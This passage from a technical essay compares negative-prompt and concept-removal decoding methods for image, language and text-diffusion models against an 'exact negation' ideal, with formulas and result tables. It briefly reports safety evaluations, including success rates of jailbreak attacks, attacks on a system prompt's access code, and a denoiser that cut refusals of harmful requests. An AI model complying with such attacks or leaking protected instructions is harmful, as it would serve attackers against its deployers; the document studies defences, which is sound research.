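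The error arises because the sampler combines an estimated posterior with a score difference that reflects the true one. If the true posterior is 0.95 and the estimate is 0.99, the sampler multiplies 5% of the gap by 99, which gives a push of about five times the gap instead of the correct 0.95 times.

Choi and colleagues also object that a fuzzy concept in an ordinary-language prompt has no well-defined complement. Their alternative, Concept Removal Guidance, estimates how strongly the unwanted concept is present instead of computing odds. At each step, it compares three noise predictions: one for the user's prompt, one for the unwanted concept and one with no prompt. The estimate rises when the prediction for the user's prompt is closer to the unwanted concept's prediction than to the unprompted one. The method adds up this evidence over the steps so far and includes a look-ahead term based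 on the current guess at the finished image.

In theory, this quantity is the log-ratio, log p(x|P) − log p(x). Choi and colleagues derive it from the log-posterior and drop the unknown log π. The user then sets a threshold τ. If the estimate is at or below τ, the sampler follows the user's prompt without any change. If it is above τ, the sampler makes the smallest change to its noise prediction that would bring the estimate down to τ. The strength of the subtraction is

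(estimate − τ) / (k × squared length of the negative direction),

where the negative direction is the unwanted concept's noise prediction minus the unprompted one, and k controls the weight of the look-ahead term. Because the strength rises in proportion to the excess over τ, a small error in the estimate makes only a small difference, unless the negative direction is very short. In practice they multiply the result by a constant greater than 1, so the change is larger than the minimum.

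A threshold of τ on the log-ratio is equivalent to a threshold of πe^τ on the posterior. The user doesn't have to know the prior π, but still has to decide how much evidence is enough. For example, a threshold of log 20 corresponds to a posterior of 0.2 if the prior is 0.01, and 0.8 if the prior is 0.04.

Choi and colleagues report that their method produced unwanted content less often on prompts designed to elicit it, while images for ordinary prompts stayed faithful. It also suppressed violence and particular artists' styles, with no extra training or separate classifier. Like exact negation, it leaves an image alone when there is little sign of the unwanted concept. But it has no stated target distribution, so these tests can measure whether it avoids the concept and keeps image quality, but not whether the remaining kinds of image keep their original proportions.

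## Self-debiasing and negative prompts in language models

In 2021, Schick and colleagues proposed self-debiasing, a decoding method that lowers a token's probability only when describing the unwanted content in the prompt makes that token more likely. This leaves most of the model's output unchanged. The method needs no training, only a short description of the attribute to avoid, such as "a threat".

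### The algorithm

At each step the model computes its next-token probabilities twice. The first set follows the text so far. The second follows the same text with a line in front of it: "The following text contains a threat:". This second set plays the part of the persona distribution. For each candidate token w, the method takes the difference

Δ(w) = p(w) − p(w|P),

where both probabilities also depend on the text so far. If Δ is zero or positive, the token gets a weight of 1. If Δ is negative, the weight is e^(λΔ), which is below 1. The method multiplies each base probability by its weight and then normalises. Here λ is a decay constant that sets how quickly the weight falls, and it has nothing to do with the λ of powered exact negation.

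The simplest version would give a weight of zero to every token with a negative Δ. Schick and colleagues softened it because a model that gives zero probability to a word that does come next has infinite perplexity. Even the softened weight sometimes rounded to zero, so they added a floor of 0.01. To avoid several attributes at once, they use one description per attribute and take each token's lowest Δ, so a token loses probability if any description makes it more likely.

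Adding token w to the text multiplies the posterior of P by p(w|P)/p(w), which is above 1 exactly when Δ is negative. Self-debiasing therefore penalises the tokens that would raise the posterior. Exact negation lowers the probability of the same tokens, but by different amounts.

### Differences in place of ratios

The table compares the weights that three rules give to a token before normalisation. For exact negation, the posterior given the text so far is 0.05.

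| Token's probability, base → persona | Self-debiasing, decay constant 10 | Negative guidance, γ = 1 | Exact negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 → 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 → 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 → 0.02 | 1 | 10 | 0.995 |

In the last row, neither self-debiasing nor exact negation gives much extra weight to a token for being unlike the persona, whereas negative guidance multiplies the token's weight by 10.

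In the first two rows, self-debiasing differs from both exact negation and negative guidance. The persona makes the rare token ten times as likely and the common token only twice as likely, so the rare token is much stronger evidence of the persona, and both rules penalise it more. Self-debiasing penalises the common token more, because the persona raises that token's probability by 0.2 and the rare token's by only 0.009.

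Exact negation changes a token's probability from p to p + (posterior odds of the persona) × Δ, so it multiplies p by 1 + (posterior odds) × Δ/p. When Δ is slightly negative, self-debiasing multiplies p by about 1 + λΔ, so the two agree if the posterior odds equal λp. With a decay constant λ of 10, self-debiasing penalizes a token of probability 0.2 as if the odds of the persona were 2, and a token of probability 0.001 as if they were 0.01. But the odds depend only on the text so far, so they should be the same for every candidate token.

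In the four-reply example, self-debiasing still comes close to the right answer. The table treats each reply as a single token, and its last column gives the total variation distance from exact negation.

| Rule | Plain | Blunt | Gushing | Threatening | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.500 | 0.292 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 0.12 |
| Exact negation | 0.600 | 0.290 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Negative guidance, γ = 1 | 0.270 | 0.031 | 0.696 | 0.003 | 0.60 |
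| The same, with weights above 1 set to 1 | 0.561 | 0.319 | 0.090 | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Self-debiasing, decay constant 10 | 0.588 | 0.317 | 0.094 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Self-debiasing, decay constant 100 | 0.702 | 0.184 | 0.113 | 0.002 | 0.11 |

The method in the fourth row uses the same ratios as negative guidance but does not reward replies that the villain avoids. This removes nearly all of the distortion, so the reward is its main cause.

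A large decay constant causes a different distortion. The villain gives blunt replies 30% of the time and the base model 29.2%, so a blunt reply is almost no evidence of the villain. Yet at a decay constant of 100, this difference of 0.008 is enough to cut the share of blunt replies from 29% to 18%.

Errors can also build up over a longer text. Suppose that at every step a tenth of the probability lies on penalised tokens and the method removes all of it. A 20-token text that avoids those tokens becomes 1/0.9^20, or about 8.2, times as probable. With a prior of 0.2, exact negation can raise a text's probability by at most a factor of 1.25, because its factors cancel from one token to the next.

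Self-debiasing also keeps no running estimate of the posterior. Once the text is plainly threatening, a line announcing a threat adds little, so the two sets of probabilities become similar and Δ shrinks towards zero. This may be what happens in one of Schick and colleagues' examples, where a prompt from a police report breaks off in the middle of a threat and the self-debiased model completes it with the same death threats as the original model, word for word. Exact negation would multiply the small remaining differences by large posterior odds.

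### Results on GPT-2

Schick and colleagues tested the method on GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by today's standards. They gave it 1,225 prompts that tend to draw toxic text from many models and had it generate 20 tokens after each. An automatic rater checked the continuations for six attributes, including threats, profanity and sexually explicit language. The table gives the average rate across the six attributes and the model's perplexity on a separate collection of ordinary text.

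| Method | Average attribute rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, decay constant 10 | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, decay constant 50 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, decay constant 100 | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Single keywords as descriptions, decay constant 100 | 22.3% | 19.5 |
| List of 403 banned words | 27.2% | not given |
| Further training on clean documents | 32.8% | 18.8 |

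The perplexity column gives some evidence of how closely the method matches exact negation. Exact negation raises the probability of any text whose posterior is below the prior, so perplexity on clean text should stay level or fall very slightly. Instead, it rose from 17.5 to 21.4, which means the typical token probability in ordinary text fell by about 18%. At a decay constant of 10, the fall was under 1%.

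On 100 of the prompts, annotators found the unwanted attributes in 25.2% of GPT2-XL's continuations and 12.7% of those generated using self-debiasing with a decay constant of 100. They also rated the self-debiased continuations slightly more fluent and coherent. However, a reader can't tell from a single continuation whether the model now produces some acceptable continuations too often.

The description matters: in the keyword row, words such as "rude" and "hateful" worked less well at a decay constant of 100 than full descriptions did at 50. The description can also fail to separate the texts it should. A second test gave RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, pairs of sentences in which one was more stereotyped. Self-debiasing reduced RoBERTa's preference for the more stereotyped sentence from 65.5% to 58.8% overall, where 50% is neutral, but for pairs about sexual orientation the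 preference rose from 64.3% to 67.9%. Schick and colleagues suggest that both sentences in such a pair may be discriminatory, so a prompt describing discrimination makes both more likely.

They also considered generating several texts and discarding those that the model itself judges to contain the attribute. If the model's posterior for the attribute were accurate, this would condition exactly on the attribute's absence. They rejected the method as inefficient, and it fails when a model constantly produces the unwanted content. For GPT2-XL, it might not have needed many samples, even on these prompts. Toxicity, the most common attribute, appeared in 61% of continuations, so if that rate held for random samples, it would have taken about 2.6 draws on average to get one without it.

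### Subtracting a negative prompt's log-ratio

Negative prompts came to language models from image generation. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* puts the negative prompt in the unprompted slot, as many image tools do, which again gives negative guidance with the wanted prompt's distribution as the base. In a blind comparison, people preferred the guided answers of GPT4All, an early open chatbot, 75% of the time. The guidance was meant to make the model follow an instruction such as "respond enthusiastically", so the figure measures how well it followed the wanted prompt more than how well it avoided a persona. On arithmetic problems, guidance towards a prompt improved accuracy at low strengths but lowered it at high strengths, even though the answers still had a valid form.

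*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) uses the method to make models follow their system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. In one set-up, the negative prompt is the same system prompt with its rules deleted, so the persona to avoid is an assistant that never received the rules. The table shows pass rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and for a version with extra training in following system prompts.

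| Test | Original, γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | Extra training, γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails with distractors | 63.3 | 78.2 | 76.8 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| Checkable instructions | 66.6 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 83.4 |
| Attacks on an access code | 55.4 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

The original model gained up to 15 points, but the retrained model's gains were within the margin of error of about four points. A likely reason is that the retrained model seldom acted as if it had not seen the rules, so there was little to remove.

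If W is a prompt that encourages a behaviour and P is one that discourages it, *PromptCD* gives each token w the score

log p(w|W) − 0.5 × log p(w|P).

The score is exactly half of log p(w|W) + (log p(w|W) − log p(w|P)), so although it seems to have no baseline, it ranks tokens in the same order as negative guidance with γ = 1 and the encouraging prompt as the baseline. Halving the score only affects random sampling, where it flattens the distribution and makes unlikely tokens more common.

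The method improved resistance to harmful requests on all four models tested. For example, the rate of safe responses to adversarial prompts rose from 41% to 97% for Llama 2 7B and from 10% to 39% for Mistral 7B. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the subtraction, because the comparison does not include a model given only the encouraging prompt.

A test of whether models follow a supplied document over their own memory does include prompt-only methods. Llama 2 7B gave the document's answer 43% of the time by default, 75% with the better of two prompts and 76% with PromptCD. It answered from memory 44% of the time by default, 15% with the prompt and 6% with PromptCD. The prompt alone therefore produced most of the increase in document answers, and the subtraction mainly reduced answers from memory further. A moderate strength again worked best, with a coefficient of 0.5 on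 the negative prompt beating both 0.2 and 0.8 across measures of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

The usual negative prompt requires a second pass through the model for every token. PromptCD took 1.65 to 1.79 times as long per token as ordinary decoding. According to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026), this kind of guidance is still not widely used when language models generate text.

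### What the plausibility cut-off can do

These decoders often depend on the plausibility cut-off from contrastive decoding, and *PromptCD* tests what happens without it. The test counts how often the output contains either the document's answer or the model's memorized one, so a low score means the model has stopped answering the question.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | PromptCD with cut-off | PromptCD without cut-off |
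|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 78.9% | 77.8% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.7% | 85.5% | 53.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.4% | 91.7% | 49.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.8% | 89.8% | 62.4% |

The cut-off clearly reduces nonsense, but *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* acknowledges that it "departs from the probabilistic interpretation" of guidance. With the cut-off, the method no longer targets p(x)/q(x)^γ, even for a single token.

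It also doesn't help with the gushing reply in the four-reply example, which passes a cut-off at a tenth of the top probability. Capping the weights at 1, as in the earlier table, keeps that reply at 9% without excluding it.

Similar decoders exist for models that answer questions about pictures. Jiang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion*, blur the parts of an image that matter most to the question and subtract the scores the model gives with the blurred image. The "persona" is then a model that guesses from language alone. They also add scores from a version of the image with those parts strengthened, and keep a plausibility cut-off. Accuracy rose by up to 6.5%.

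### Methods closer to the complement

Some decoders use the probability that the unwanted attribute is absent. GeDi (Krause et al., 2020) uses a small language model that can generate either of two classes of text, such as toxic and non-toxic. It scores each candidate token under both classes and uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that the text belongs to the wanted class. It then multiplies the large model's next-token probabilities by a power of that probability. If the two classes are the persona and its absence, this has the form of powered exact negation, p(1−q)^λ.

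A two-class posterior needs a model of the persona's absence, which subtraction does not. Schick and colleagues object that earlier methods of this sort need large sets of training examples or other outside resources. In return, the posterior

q(x) = π p(x|P) / (π p(x|P) + (1−π) p(x|not P))

lies between 0 and 1 for any assumed prior, so the method never has to clip negative probabilities. A wrong prior still distorts the result. In the four-reply example, assuming a prior of 0.5 instead of 0.2 leaves 0.3% threats and lowers blunt replies from 29% to 22%.

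*Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (Park, Yang and Jung, 2025) also begins with the complement. The goal is for a model to write many different stories from one prompt, so the content to avoid is every story it has already written. The starting formula multiplies the base probability of the next token by 1−q for each earlier story, where q is the probability that the new text matches that story. This is exact negation applied to several stories, with the matches treated as independent.

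They then replace log(1−q) with −αq, where α is an adjustable constant. With α = 1, the approximation is accurate only when q is small.

| Match probability q | Exact weight, 1−q | Approximate weight, e^(−q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

The corresponding guidance strength is αq, compared with q/(1−q) for exact negation. The approximation keeps the most useful property of exact negation: it barely affects outputs with a low posterior. However, it cannot rule out an output that certainly matches, because the weight never falls below e^(−α).

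After two further changes, the method is no longer probabilistic. First, it uses only the largest penalty among the earlier stories instead of their sum, to avoid penalising a token too heavily as stories accumulate. Second, it replaces the match probability with a similarity measure. Early in a story, this measure mostly compares the model's internal representations of words, and later it gives more weight to the meaning of the whole passage.

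With Mistral 7B on one set of prompts, an automated judge scored the stories' diversity at 65.4, compared with 25.3 for the best competing method. About 2% of the stories degenerated into broken text. Using only the word-level penalty raised the diversity score to 69.8 and the share of broken stories to 15%. These tests measure how much the stories differ from each other, which is not the goal of conditioning. An earlier story is an ordinary output of the model, so strictly excluding it would leave the distribution of new stories almost unchanged.

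### Removing noise from text

Some language models generate text by diffusion. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, predicting a distribution over tokens for every blank at once. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) adapted the Safe Denoiser to such models, using 500 to 1,000 examples of unsafe text as references.

For images, the Safe Denoiser corrects the model's guess at the clean picture. For text, the guess is a list of token probabilities, so the same identity gives

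p + (posterior odds) × (p − p_unsafe)

at each position. This is exact negation's subtraction of probabilities. But the odds and the unsafe distribution are only estimates, so the subtraction can give negative values. Yusuf and colleagues therefore apply the correction to log-probabilities, which gives each token the weight

p × (p/p_unsafe)^(strength).

The implementation is thus negative guidance with a strength that varies during generation.

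The change matters most for tokens that never appear at that position in the references. The implementation gives these tokens a tiny unsafe probability, about two in a billion for a vocabulary of 50,000. Suppose two tokens each have a base probability of 0.2, and one has an unsafe probability of 0.1 while the other never appears in the references. At a strength of 0.1, subtracting probabilities gives them scores of 0.21 and 0.22, whereas subtracting log-probabilities makes the second almost six times as likely as the first.

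The strength also starts high, because it depends on how well the text so far fits the references, and a row of blanks fits every reference. The formula in the paper's appendix gives a starting strength of about 1 for MDLM, a small model, and about 10 for the larger LLaDA. The true odds at that point are the prior odds, which should be close to zero if unsafe text is a small part of the training data, as the method assumes. Yusuf and colleagues chose strong early guidance because earlier work had found that guidance should start strong and fade.

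The method lowered the share of unsafe continuations from 38.4% to 32.6% for MDLM and from 19.8% to 14.8% for LLaDA. It also lowered the success rate of one attack designed for text diffusion models from 45.6% to 29.6% on an instruction-tuned LLaDA. The success rate of another such attack fell only from 59.5% to 57.4%.

As a side effect, the denoiser reduced the instruction-tuned LLaDA's refusal rate on harmful requests without a special attack from 87.4% to 6.6%, while the rate of successful attacks barely changed, from 4.6% to 4.2%. Most refusals were replaced by replies that the judges counted as neither refusals nor successful attacks. Refusals are safe text, so exact negation would have kept them and made them slightly more common. Yusuf and colleagues caution that automatic judges may be sensitive to style, which could account for part of the drop in refusals.

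A follow-up from October 2026, *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues), states that the original implementation has no theoretical guarantee of safety. It proves that the correction at a position is exact when its strength equals the posterior odds that the position is unsafe. Its method, SADDER, approximates this by applying the correction only at positions where the model's internal activations are closer to the average for harmful responses than to the average for safe ones.

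The table shows LLaDA's results on two sets of unsafe prompts. The perplexity is for the model's continuations of harmless prompts, using the settings and references chosen for each set. "Best of eight" generates eight texts and keeps the one with the highest safety score.

| Method | Unsafe, first set | Perplexity | Unsafe, second set | Perplexity | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.6% | 17.5 | 38.6% | 17.5 | 32 |
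| Safety-Aware Denoiser | 32.4% | 30.0 | 27.1% | 47.1 | 32 |
| SADDER | 29.4% | 18.4 | 29.9% | 27.8 | 32 |
| Best of eight | 19.0% | 19.5 | 18.6% | 19.5 | 256 |

The original denoiser made harmless continuations much less natural, although an earlier measure of their similarity to reference texts had hardly changed. Limiting the correction to suspicious positions removed most of this damage on the first set and about two thirds of it on the second, as expected if the damage came from guidance where the posterior was low. Selecting among finished texts avoided the most unsafe content and did little damage, but took eight times as many model calls. On another model, Dream, however, the original denoiser at a high strength produced fewer unsafe continuations than SADDER on both sets.

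None of these language-model experiments compares exact negation with negative guidance on a persona. Niu and colleagues come closest with a preliminary comparison of subtracting probabilities and subtracting logits, but it concerned toxicity.
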